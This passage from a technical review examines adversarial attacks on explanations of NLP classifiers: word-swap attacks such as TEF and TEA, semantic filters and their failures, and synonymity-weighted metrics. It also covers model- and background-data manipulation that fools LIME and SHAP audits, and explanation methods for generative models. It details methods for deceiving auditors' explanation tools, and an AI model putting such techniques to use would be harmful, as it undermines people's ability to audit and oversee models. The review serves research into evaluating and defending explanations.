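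Attacks also filter their candidates, but the filters catch some kinds of error better than others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, similarity in the synonym embedding scored 0.98 at separating right-sense synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 at separating right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones.

Sentence encoders, which compare whole texts or passages, did worse. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a news item with random common words, the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score stayed above roughly 0.80. Swapping in antonyms lowered the score about as much as swapping in synonyms. TEF's altered texts mostly scored above 0.7 on the same encoder, which Ivankay and colleagues offer as evidence that the changes are hard to notice. By Chiang and Lee's measurements, many texts with random words in them would also score above 0.7.

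### What do human readers think?

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate how much they agreed that an attack's changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They had proposed 4 (agree) as the minimum. TextFooler, the label attack from which Sinha and colleagues developed ExplainFooler, averaged 3.28, and an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

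Raising TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match people's judgements and adding a grammar check reduced the attack's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

Such rules might weaken explanation attacks less than label attacks, since explanation attacks have an easier goal. A label attack on a film review benefits from turning praise into criticism, whereas an explanation attack has to discard any swap that flips the label. But an explanation attack keeps the candidate that changes the scores most, and a word that introduces a new person or topic is a good candidate. The label check does little to prevent this, particularly in news classification, where a story can change completely and still be labelled world news.

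The results of human checks depend heavily on the question asked. Yang and colleagues asked postgraduates to rate how well their explanation attacks kept the meaning, and the average rating after one swap was about 2.7 out of 3. *Double Perturbation* (2021) had annotators judge the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences, but for only 71% of sentences that an attack had already altered. Judging sentiment is a looser test than judging meaning, since replacing "rumsfeld" with "clinton" changes the meaning but would usually leave the sentiment the same.

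Later work uses large language models to check the swaps. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) used one to screen changes to questions, then asked people whether the meaning differed substantially in 50 examples from each of three data sets. They found no substantial difference in 98% and 94% of the examples from two sets of arithmetic problems and in 88% of those from StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. In *perturber* (2026), a language model rated 74% of word-level edits as keeping the meaning, compared with 100% of formatting changes. Better screening seems to help, but even recent tools for editing words change the meaning of a noticeable share of texts.

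### Misspelling, deletion, synonyms and inflection

*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of edit on the 872 validation sentences of SST-2, using integrated gradients (IG) to explain a RoBERTa classifier. An attack succeeded if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the old and new attributions fell below a threshold (0.6 for misspellings). Attacks could usually change up to 30% of the words.

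| Edit | Words changed, on average | Success | Sentences with changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% | 8.5% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% | 5.6% |
| Inflection (another form of the same word) | 2.0 | 39.5% | 1.3% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% | 5.0% |

The last column presumably comes from a sentence encoder, which Atmakuri and colleagues used to check meaning, so it probably misses many changes.

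A misspelling often preserves the meaning for a person but not for the model. Most readers will recognise "astoumding" as "astounding", but a classifier's tokenizer is likely to split the unfamiliar spelling into pieces that carry little of the original word's meaning. The model may then have to rely on other words in the sentence, and if it does, the explanation should shift to those words too. Some misspellings, such as "shoot-'em-jp" for "shoot-'em-up", would also puzzle people.

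The misspelling attack also targets the word with the highest score, which makes success easier. Suppose that four words have scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a misspelling reduces the first score to 0 without affecting the others. The cosine similarity is then

$$\frac{0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2}\;\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.38.$$

This counts as a success, although the only change is that an unrecognisable word no longer gets credit. Atmakuri and colleagues found that the similarities for misspellings cluster around 0.4.

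Deletion does the opposite and removes the words with the lowest scores. Removing one such word succeeded for only 7% of sentences, and the 32.1% in the table required a greedy search that removed three words on average. The table therefore doesn't rank the four kinds of edit fairly. Misspelling might look much weaker if it had to start with the least important words. Deletion might look stronger if it could start with the most important ones, but deleting "dreadful" from a review would change its meaning.

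Changing inflections gives the most convincing evidence of instability. Changing a verb's tense or making a noun plural may produce bad grammar, but it rarely changes what a film review is about or whether the reviewer liked the film. IG's attributions still changed enough to count as a success for 39.5% of the sentences. Atmakuri and colleagues report no results for randomly chosen inflections, so it is unclear how much of this effect comes from the search and how much would occur with any change of word form.

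### Replacements from a language model

Atmakuri and colleagues also tried hiding a word and using BERT to predict replacements. They rejected this method because BERT predicts from the rest of the sentence alone, so its replacements fit the context but are often unrelated to the hidden word. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit in "a ___ film".

Ivankay and colleagues used this method for TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA), their successor to TEF. TEA ranks words the same way as TEF, hides the highest-ranked ones, and takes 15 candidate replacements for each from DistilBERT. It then chooses among the candidates as TEF does.

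TEA hides several words at once to save time. For a 100-word text in which it may change 15 words, hiding five at a time means running DistilBERT three times instead of 15. This makes TEA about as fast as TEF, but leaves DistilBERT with less context about what the missing words meant.

Along with the attack, Ivankay and colleagues introduced a new definition of robustness, which divides the change in the attribution by the change in the text:

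$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s}\; \frac{d\big[A(\tilde s, F, l),\, A(s, F, l)\big]}{d_s(\tilde s, s)}$$

The numerator is the same distance as in TEF, $1 - (\mathrm{PCC} + 1)/2$, where PCC is the Pearson correlation between the two attributions. The denominator $d_s$ measures how far apart the two texts are. One version converts the cosine similarity from a sentence encoder into a distance in the same way. A high $k$ means a small change in the text causes a large change in the explanation, so a higher $k$ indicates lower robustness.

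The definition addresses a weakness in TEF's definition, under which an attack gets the same credit whether it changes the text slightly or ruins it. For example, in "press the delete key", which a classifier labelled negative, TEA replaced "press" with "hit", while TEF replaced it with "newspaper".

| Attack | Altered text | Pearson correlation | Text similarity | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA | hit the delete key | −0.05 | 0.98 | 30 |
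| TEF | newspaper the delete key | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.1 |

TEA's change in attribution is (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525, compared with 0.2 for TEF, so it is 2.6 times as large. Most of the gap in $k$ comes from the denominator, which is about 0.02 for TEA and 0.2 for TEF. (The published values of $k$ fit the formula if the similarities in the table are already on its scale from 0 to 1.)

With such small denominators, $k$ is very sensitive to the sentence encoder. A published similarity of 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985 before rounding, so the same attribution change could give a $k$ anywhere between 21 and 35. The encoders' weakness matters even more here than in a filter, because if an encoder fails to detect a change in meaning, the denominator stays small and a swap that should count against the attack increases the attack's score.

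This appears to have happened in a sports story about the Patriots' winning streak and Ben Roethlisberger, Pittsburgh's rookie quarterback. TEA changed the headline from "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers", which has Roethlisberger playing against his own team. The similarity was 0.97, the correlation between the attributions fell to 0.02, and $k$ was 14.9. TEF's version, "hoodwink at the zou: suis vs. the wave", is gibberish but had a $k$ of only 3.4. A reader would notice TEF's changes at once, but might take TEA's headline for an ordinary one about a different game.

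Ivankay and colleagues compared the attacks by the area under the curve of $k$ over the whole range of perturbation ratios, using TEF's five data sets and its combinations of models and explanation methods. In most cases, TEA's area was 30% to 50% larger than TEF's when a sentence encoder measured the distance between texts, and 50% to 150% larger when the increase in perplexity was the measure. TEA also lowered the correlation between attributions further, so its advantage doesn't come only from the denominator of $k$.

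Lower perplexity shows that TEA's texts are more fluent, as one would expect when a language model proposes the words, but it doesn't show that they keep the original meaning. For example, "Clinton" is a fluent replacement for "rumsfeld" but names a different person. The perplexity version of $k$ has another problem, which is that it divides by the relative increase in perplexity. If an altered text has lower perplexity than the original, the denominator is negative, and so is $k$.

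TEA's texts also contained fewer new grammatical errors than TEF's, according to LanguageTool, a free grammar checker. But when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 grammatical news items, LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per item.

The definition favours small changes to the text, but TEA's published algorithm picks the candidate with the largest change in attribution and never measures the distance between the texts. A search that maximised $k$ itself would probably find higher values, and with a better sentence encoder it would also penalise swaps like "steelers".

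### Partial credit for a synonym

Both changes in meaning and the measure of similarity between explanations can make an attack look more successful than it was. Suppose an attack replaces "worried" with "alarmed", and "alarmed" takes the same place in LIME's list. A reader would probably consider the two explanations equivalent, but a measure that compares the lists word by word counts "worried" as lost and "alarmed" as new.

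Burger (2025), in *Improving Robustness Estimates in Natural Language Explainable AI*, proposes correcting this with synonymity weighting. The attack records each word it replaces and the replacement, so a program can pair them. An unchanged word gets a full point if it appears in both lists. A replaced word gets a score between 0 and 1, depending on how similar it is to its replacement.

In one of Burger's examples, a patient has been feeling "really sick", has a rash all over the body and is worried about the cause. The attack changed "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". LIME's lists before and after were:

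| Place | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The lists share "rash", "body", "feeling" and "over", and contain ten distinct words between them, so the Jaccard index (shared words divided by distinct words) is 4/10 = 0.40. With synonymity weighting it rises to 0.64, which means that the three replaced words earned about 2.4 points between them:

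$$\frac{4 + 2.4}{10} = 0.64$$

Even perfect synonyms would raise the index only to 7/10, because each replaced pair still counts as two distinct words in the denominator. Burger also describes a version that counts each pair once, which would make the denominator 7. The same credit would then give 0.91, so the choice of denominator affects the index more than the exact similarity of "worried" and "alarmed" does.

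The credit comes from word vectors trained on Twitter posts rather than an embedding that pushes opposites apart, so a pair of opposites or the names of two politicians can get substantial credit. Burger acknowledges that such vectors don't distinguish a word's senses and would probably find some similarity even between "good" and "frog". He suggests using a thesaurus instead, with full credit for listed synonyms and none for other words. Chiang and Lee found few synonyms with the right sense among attack candidates, so a thesaurus would probably give credit to far fewer swaps.

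Other measures, such as the Pearson correlation in TEF, compare scores position by position and ignore the words, so replacing a word counts as no change if the new word has the same score. Synonymity weighting makes word-based measures somewhat tolerant of replacements too, but how tolerant depends on how close the new word is in meaning to the original.

### Recounting earlier attacks

Burger applied the weighting to finished attacks on LIME explanations of DistilBERT classifiers. The attacks used XAIFooler's search method on gender-bias tweets and symptom descriptions, in batches of 50 for each combination of measure and threshold. At the 50% threshold, an attack succeeds if it lowers the similarity between the old and new explanations below 0.5. The table gives the success rates before and after weighting.

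| Measure | Tweets, standard | Tweets, weighted | Symptoms, standard | Symptoms, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| "Kendall's tau" | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| RBO, $p$ = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| RBO, $p$ = 0.7 | 28% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, $p$ = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |

(Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved, with a penalty for missing words.)

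As in the earlier tests by Burger, Walter and Le, "Kendall's tau" counts the places where the two lists have different words. The rash example confirms this, although Burger describes the measure as counting pairs of words whose order has reversed. The lists differ in all seven places, and the published similarity is 0. The real Kendall correlation for the four shared words is 0.67, since only "rash" and "body" changed order. Weighting raises the published figure only to 0.23, because "alarmed" and "sickly" are the only replacements in the same places as the words they replaced. The near-perfect success rates in this row therefore reflect an unusually harsh measure, and weighting does little to fix it.

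Rank-biased overlap (RBO), the measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, looks much more dependable at $p$ = 0.5, but much of this stability follows from its formula. The top word alone carries half the weight. If the two lists have different top words, RBO is at most 0.5. If they have the same top word, they share at least one word in the first two places, one in the first three, and so on, which gives at least

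$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \dots \approx 0.69.$$

No similarity value falls between 0.5 and 0.69. A threshold of 50% or 60% therefore tests only whether the top word has changed, which explains why the success rates are the same at both thresholds (40% for tweets and 24% for symptom descriptions). Giving credit for synonyms further down the list can't raise the similarity above 0.5, so a success could be lost only if the new top word had directly replaced the old one.

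Since the rates did not change, apparently few or none of the successful attacks merely replaced a top word with a synonym that kept the same rank. In one symptom description, the attack changed "heartburn" to "indigestion", and the word fell from first place to fifth while "choking" moved into first. Weighting raised RBO only from 0.16 to 0.17. At the stricter 40% threshold, however, where credit lower down the list can affect the result, weighting reduced the success rate at $p$ = 0.5 from 26% to 17% for tweets and from 18% to 14% for symptom descriptions.

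Some of the published weighted RBO values do not follow from the formula. For the rash example, Burger gives a weighted RBO of 0.88 at $p$ = 0.5, up from 0.40. But the top words are "rash" and "body", and the attack replaced neither, so the value can't exceed 0.5. With 0.8 points for each replaced word, the formula gives about 0.46. It is unclear whether the same problem affects the recount.

### Would a new attack fail?

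The collapse of the Jaccard results looks dramatic partly because each attack stopped once the similarity fell below the threshold, which left most successes only just below it. At the 50% threshold, successful attacks on tweets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.46. A little credit for synonyms was enough to raise that average to 0.61, above the threshold. For symptom descriptions, the average rose from 0.47 to 0.57.

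Burger did not rerun the attacks with the weighted measure guiding the search, which would have taken more than a month of computing. He argues that this makes his conclusions understated, since weighting should never lower the similarity. That is a reason to expect fewer successes among the existing texts, but it doesn't show what a new search would find. An attacker who knew about the weighting would avoid swaps that only put a synonym in the original word's place on the list, and would look for swaps that reorder the other words. The search could also continue past the point where the old one stopped. A new attack would therefore probably succeed more often than the recount suggests, though perhaps less often than in the original results.

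The recount shows that the Jaccard index and Spearman's footrule counted many renamed words as changed explanations. The 88% and 98% success rates are too high as estimates of how often LIME gives a substantially different reason. However, the weighted rates of 0% and 8% do not show that LIME would resist an attack designed for the weighted measure.

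## Do the findings extend to Shapley values and large generative models?

The word-swap attacks described so far targeted integrated gradients (IG), LIME and several simpler methods, but not SHAP. The models were also tiny compared with the language models people use in 2026. Most of the evidence behind SHAP's reputation for being easy to fool comes from attacks that change the model or SHAP's comparison data rather than the input.

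### Attacks that change the model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and expects an auditor to examine it with one of these methods. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, which they make by altering or removing features of a real one. These inputs often look unlike real data, so a second classifier can learn to tell them apart. The company then deploys a combined model:

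$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the discriminatory model and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real people get decisions from $f$, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure $\psi$.

*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) gives a version with LIME and COMPAS, a data set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. In this version, $f$ used only race, and $\psi$ used only one or two invented features uncorrelated with race. A random forest learned to separate real records from LIME's artificial ones. LIME then attributed the importance to the invented features for 100% of the records, although the combined model made the same predictions as $f$.

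The original experiments also covered loan records and crime figures for US communities. The attack fooled SHAP too, though less thoroughly than LIME. The formulas for the two methods suggest a reason. Suppose there are $n$ features, the detector recognises every artificial input, and the outputs of $f$ and $\psi$ differ by $\Delta$ on the real input. The real input affects a feature's Shapley value only in the orders where that feature is added last, which make up $1/n of all orders. Each Shapley value therefore equals the value for $\psi$ plus $\Delta/n$. An equal-weight LIME fit over all deletion patterns adds only $\Delta/2^{n-1}$ to each score. With ten features and $\Delta = 1$, the real model adds 0.1 to every Shapley value but about 0.002 to every LIME score. Even with SHAP, the addition is the same for race as for every other feature, so the auditor sees a sign that something is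 missing but cannot tell what it is.

Similar attacks exist for text classifiers. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a classifier with a second network that barely affects the predictions but dominates the gradients. *Tamp-X* alters a text classifier's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The altered classifiers almost always gave the same labels as the originals, but their gradient-based and perturbation-based explanations both differed significantly from the originals'.

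These attacks matter when the owner of a model is dishonest. They don't show that an outsider could change SHAP's explanation by rewording a text. Defences against them, such as *SHLIME* (2025), also address a different problem from word swaps.

### Attacks that change SHAP's comparison data

For tabular data, SHAP usually replaces an absent feature with values from a set of other records, called the background data. Baniecki and Biecek (2022), in *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations*, used a genetic algorithm to alter this background data without changing the model. They tested the method on prediction tasks from healthcare and finance.

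A linear model shows why this works. In such a model, the SHAP score of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the background average. Suppose a loan model subtracts 0.01 from an applicant's score for each year of age. For the same 60-year-old and the same decision, age gets a SHAP score of −0.20 if the average age in the background data is 40, but only −0.05 if it is 55.

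Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, point out that the genetic algorithm can produce unrealistic records, and statistical tests consistently detected its changes in their experiments. SHAP often uses only a sample of the background data (some of the SHAP library's programs take 100 records). Their own attack chooses this sample with unequal probabilities, without inventing or editing any records. This typically reduced the score of a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, by about 90% on two data sets and about 50% on two others. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the selection.

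Changing how features are encoded can also alter SHAP explanations. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a vendor who, before an auditor sees the data, groups continuous values into brackets to lower the SHAP rank of a protected feature.

| Attack | What it changes | Data | Explanation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainFooler | The input text | Text | IG, LIME |
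| Slack and colleagues | The model | Tables | LIME, SHAP |
| *Tamp-X* | The model's activations | Text | Gradient-based and perturbation-based |
| Baniecki and Biecek | The background data | Tables | SHAP |
| Laberge and colleagues | The choice of background records | Tables | SHAP |

To explain a text, SHAP normally replaces removed words with a blank or a mask token, so there may be no background data to manipulate. The person who runs SHAP still chooses the replacement, but someone who only submits texts does not.

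### What would word swaps do to Shapley values?

There is little direct evidence on how word swaps affect SHAP explanations. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists only one attack on explanations of language models, Sinha and colleagues' attack on IG and LIME. The list omits TextExplanationFooler and XAIFooler, so it may also have missed a word-swap attack on SHAP.

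The Shapley formula does limit what a swap can do. Suppose that replacing one word changes the model's output by at most $\varepsilon$, both on the full text and on every shortened version of it. Then no Shapley value can change by more than $\varepsilon$:

- The replaced word's value is an average of outputs with the word minus outputs without it. Only the outputs with the word change, so the average changes by at most $\varepsilon$.
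- Another word's contribution changes only in orders where the replaced word arrives first, which is half of them. Each of those contributions is a difference between two changed outputs, so it changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the average changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

IG has no such limit. However, the limit for Shapley values depends on the model's outputs for fragments of the text, while an explanation attack requires only that the full text keep its label. Removing a word can barely change the output for the full text, because other words support the same label, but change it a lot for fragments without those words.

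The two-word review "dreadful, awful" from the start of the report illustrates this. The model outputs the larger of the two words' numbers, 1.00 and 0.99, and the Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495. Suppose that an attacker replaces "awful" with "poor", and that the model represents "poor" by 0.20. The output for the full review is still exactly 1.00, but the output for the second word alone falls from 0.99 to 0.20. The Shapley values become

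$$\phi_{\text{dreadful}} = \frac{1.00 + 0.80}{2} = 0.90, \qquad \phi_{\text{poor}} = \frac{0.20 + 0}{2} = 0.10.$$

This swap changes the Shapley values a great deal but does not change IG, which gives all the credit to "dreadful" both before and after. The earlier swap of the numbers 1.00 and 0.99 had the opposite effect. Which method looks more stable therefore depends on the swaps used in the attack, and a test that uses texts built against IG could miss the swaps that affect SHAP most.

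### How SHAP works on text

Kernel SHAP, like LIME, has sampling noise, so a test of word swaps would need repeated runs on the unchanged text as a baseline.

Partition SHAP, a version in the SHAP library often used for text, reduces the number of subsets by arranging the tokens in a tree of groups. It hides large groups first, then splits them into smaller ones until it reaches single tokens. The results are Owen values, which average only over orders in which each group's members arrive together. If the program reaches its limit on model runs before splitting a group, the tokens in that group share the credit.

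This avoids random sampling, but the scores now depend on the grouping. Suppose that a classifier marks a message as urgent (output 1) if it contains "leak" and at least one of "gas" and "smell". For the message "gas leak smell", the scores under different groupings are:

| Word | No groups (Shapley values) | "gas leak" grouped | "leak smell" grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| gas | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| leak | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
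| smell | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 |

"Gas" and "smell" play the same role in this model and have equal Shapley values, but either grouping gives one of them some credit and the other none. Swapping in a word with a different number of tokens can change the grouping, so it could change these scores even if the classifier treats the old and new words exactly alike. An attack on Partition SHAP might therefore succeed because of the tree rather than the model.

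The explanation also depends on what replaces the hidden words. Deleting them changes the positions of the other words. Using a mask token keeps the positions but may give the classifier input unlike its training data. Although BERT is pre-trained with mask tokens, a classifier based on it is normally fine-tuned on complete texts. Most generative models have no mask token.

### Broken sentences and LIME-LLM

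Both methods thus run a model on texts that nobody would write. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad" after deletion. The model's output for such a fragment may reveal more about how it handles broken English than about why it labelled the original sentence negative. Broken sentences are also easy to detect, which makes model-altering attacks possible.

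LIME-LLM keeps LIME's linear fit but has a large language model fill the gaps:

1. Choose which words of the text to keep and which to hide.
2. Ask the language model to replace the hidden words while leaving the others exactly as they are. Half of the new texts should keep the original label and half should get a different one.
3. Run the classifier on the 20 new texts.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words were kept.

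Mihaila and colleagues tested it on BERT classifiers with 50 texts each from SST-2, HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (sentences labelled for grammatical acceptability). They used ROC-AUC to compare the scores with the words human annotators had marked as important. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores would give 0.5.

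| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest figure in each column, but LIME's poor result on CoLA may come from a sign error. Mihaila and colleagues argue that LIME did poorly because broken sentences carry no signal about grammar. But having no signal should give about 0.5, and LIME got 0.255. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM. All the CoLA test sentences were unacceptable, so scores computed for the label "acceptable" would run in the opposite direction. If that happened, the table is weak evidence of how much harm deletion does.

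LIME-LLM is also somewhat circular. It tends to hide words that already seem important, then prompts a language model to change the label by replacing them. The explanation may therefore partly reflect which words the language model treats as important. Agreement with human annotators can't rule this out, because a language model is likely to pick the same words they do.

Mihaila and colleagues did not test LIME-LLM against word swaps. Fluent samples might make its explanations steadier, but a swap could also lead the language model to fill the gaps differently, and using only 20 samples would do little to average out such differences.

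### What is there to explain in a generated answer?

An explanation of a classifier concerns the score of one label from a fixed set. A generative model produces text token by token, so whoever wants an explanation first has to choose a number to explain.

The simplest choice is to use the generative model as a classifier. A program prompts the model for a label, reads the probability of each label as the next token, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If "positive" has a probability of 0.03 and "negative" 0.01, the rescaled values are 0.75 and 0.25. The rescaling hides how low both raw probabilities were, and it can turn a tiny change in them into a large change in the scores.

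Another choice is the probability of one particular token in an answer. SyntaxShap, for example, explains next-token predictions and uses the grammatical structure of the sentence to limit which combinations of words it tests. Mihaila and colleagues note its use with GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. For a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$, a program can add up the log-probabilities of the tokens:

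$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

It keeps the answer fixed and measures how much less likely the answer becomes when parts of the prompt are missing. This requires access to token probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

*TokenSHAP* (2024) needs only the model's generated text. It has the model answer the full prompt, then versions of the prompt with some tokens removed, and scores each version by how similar its answer is to the original. From these scores, it estimates how much each token contributes to reproducing the original answer. Like Kernel SHAP, it tests only a sample of the possible subsets of tokens.

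This introduces two kinds of noise for a system that generates its answers with some randomness, because the program draws subsets at random and the same subset can produce different answers. The similarity measure is another weak point. "Yes, aspirin is safe for children" and "No, aspirin is not safe for children" use nearly the same words but give opposite advice. Chiang and Lee found that sentence encoders react about as much to synonyms as to antonyms, so an encoder may rate these answers as similar. A word that reverses the advice would then get little credit.

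An explanation attack also needs a new definition for generative models. In an attack on a classifier, the altered text must get the same label as the original. A long generated answer will probably change slightly after any word swap, so the attacker needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. Few swaps will meet a strict rule, but under a loose one the explanation may change because the answer changed.

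Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, score a language model's stated reasons instead of the words in the text. They ask the model for a label's probability, its reasons for the label and a weight for each reason. They then change the weights slightly, give them back to the model with the same text, and record the new probability it reports. A linear fit estimates how strongly each stated reason affects the reported probability. They consider LIME's word scores of limited use for such models, but they also say that their own coefficients describe how the model responds to changed weights and should not be taken as the mechanism behind its decision.

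Word-swap attacks would need adapting to LAMP too. If the model gives "poor acting" as a reason for one version of a review and "weak performances" for the other, anyone comparing the explanations has to decide whether these are the same reason before comparing their coefficients.

### Ordinary errors and model size

The most direct evidence on larger models comes from *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compares two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, with four decoder models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. An encoder turns a complete text into vectors, from which a final layer predicts the label. A decoder generates text, and Zhang and colleagues read its label from next-token probabilities.

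They explained each prediction with leave-one-out scores, then edited the text and explained it again. The edits imitated ordinary errors and rewording:

- swapping neighbouring letters or deleting letters
- replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, deleting words or shuffling nearby ones
- translating the whole text into German and back

Each kind of edit had three levels of severity, affecting 5%, 10% or 20% of the letters or words where this applied. With 200 texts from each of three data sets, this gave 64,800 comparisons. The table shows the flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the most important word changed.

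| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 |

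On average, the decoders' flip rate was 73% lower than the encoders'. The decoders' five most important words also changed less. The Jaccard index between the old and new top fives was about 0.61 for the encoders and between 0.85 and 0.89 for the decoders.

As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Even the smallest decoder has over 50 times as many parameters as either encoder. Comparing models within each decoder family is more informative about size. The flip rate was about 45% lower for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for the 8-billion-parameter one. It was 19% lower for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one, with almost no change on SST-2. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and all of them date from 2024.

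A more serious doubt about the encoder results is that RoBERTa may have given every text the same label. It kept its label in 100% of the comparisons on all three data sets, even though some edits deleted a fifth of the words. Some of those deletions should have removed the only word that made a short review positive or negative. RoBERTa might label every text the same way if nobody had trained its final layer for the task. Its probabilities would then barely depend on the text, and tiny differences would decide which word ranked first in the explanation. Zhang and colleagues report neither the encoders' accuracy nor any training for these tasks. Without those details, the large gap between encoders and decoders is weak evidence that decoders have more stable explanations.

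The decoders' low flip rates could also result from how the program breaks ties. When several words tie for first place, the program picks the leftmost one. If a decoder is so confident that deleting any single word leaves its recorded probability unchanged, every word scores zero and the first word of the text is picked both times. The explanation then counts as stable although it contains no information. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out effects of high confidence by looking only at comparisons where the label stayed the same. The decoders' flip rates remained low, between 0.075 and 0.133, but this check doesn't detect ties.

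Flip rates varied greatly with the kind of edit. Deleting words gave rates of 0.834 for the encoders and 0.198 for the decoders, and shuffling gave 0.692 and 0.221. Synonyms and back-translation gave about 0.03 for the encoders and 0.02 for the decoders. Part of this difference may come from how flips are measured. The published formula compares the position of the top word, so deleting an earlier word would count as a flip even if the same word stayed on top, while a synonym in the same place would not.

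The encoders' rate for back-translation is still surprisingly low, given that translating a text into German and back often changes its word order. Perhaps many texts came back unchanged. The number of synonym replacements is rounded down, so the 5% setting would change nothing in a sentence of fewer than 20 words. It would help to know how many texts the edits changed.

Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME on 180 comparisons with BERT and SST-2. LIME had a flip rate of 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out on the same comparisons. They do not report how often LIME's top word changes between runs on the same text, so sampling noise may account for some or all of the difference.

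The program made these edits at random, whereas an attacker would try many and keep the most damaging. Suppose that each synonym edit has a 2% chance of changing a decoder's top word, independently of the others. An attacker would then succeed on about 26% of texts with 15 edits to try, and on about 64% with 50. The true figures could be much lower, because real edits to the same text are not independent. Some texts have a clear top word that hardly any synonym would displace. A low flip rate under ordinary errors is useful to a company that wants its explanations to survive typing mistakes, but it does not reliably estimate how well a large model's explanations would withstand a search like XAIFooler's.

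## Does a changed explanation show that the explanation method is wrong?

An explanation attack produces two attributions, one for the original text and one for the altered text. The difference between them is evidence against the explanation method only if a correct explanation would have stayed about the same. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* why many researchers expected correct explanations to stay similar.

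They separate an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. What they call the prediction assumption holds that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions "if and only if its reasoning is similar". The argument behind explanation attacks then runs as follows:

1. The altered text is similar to the original.
2. The model gives both texts the same label.
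3. By the prediction assumption, the model's reasoning was similar too.
4. A faithful explanation would therefore be similar, so a method whose explanation changes a lot is unfaithful.

Step 1 often fails because a swap changes the meaning, but step 3 can fail even when every replacement is a perfect synonym. "If and only if" combines two claims. The first, that different decisions on similar inputs come from different reasoning, is hard to dispute. Explanation attacks rely on the second, that similar decisions come from similar reasoning, which is much less certain. Jacovi and Goldberg stated the assumption because others were relying on it, and left evaluating it to later work.

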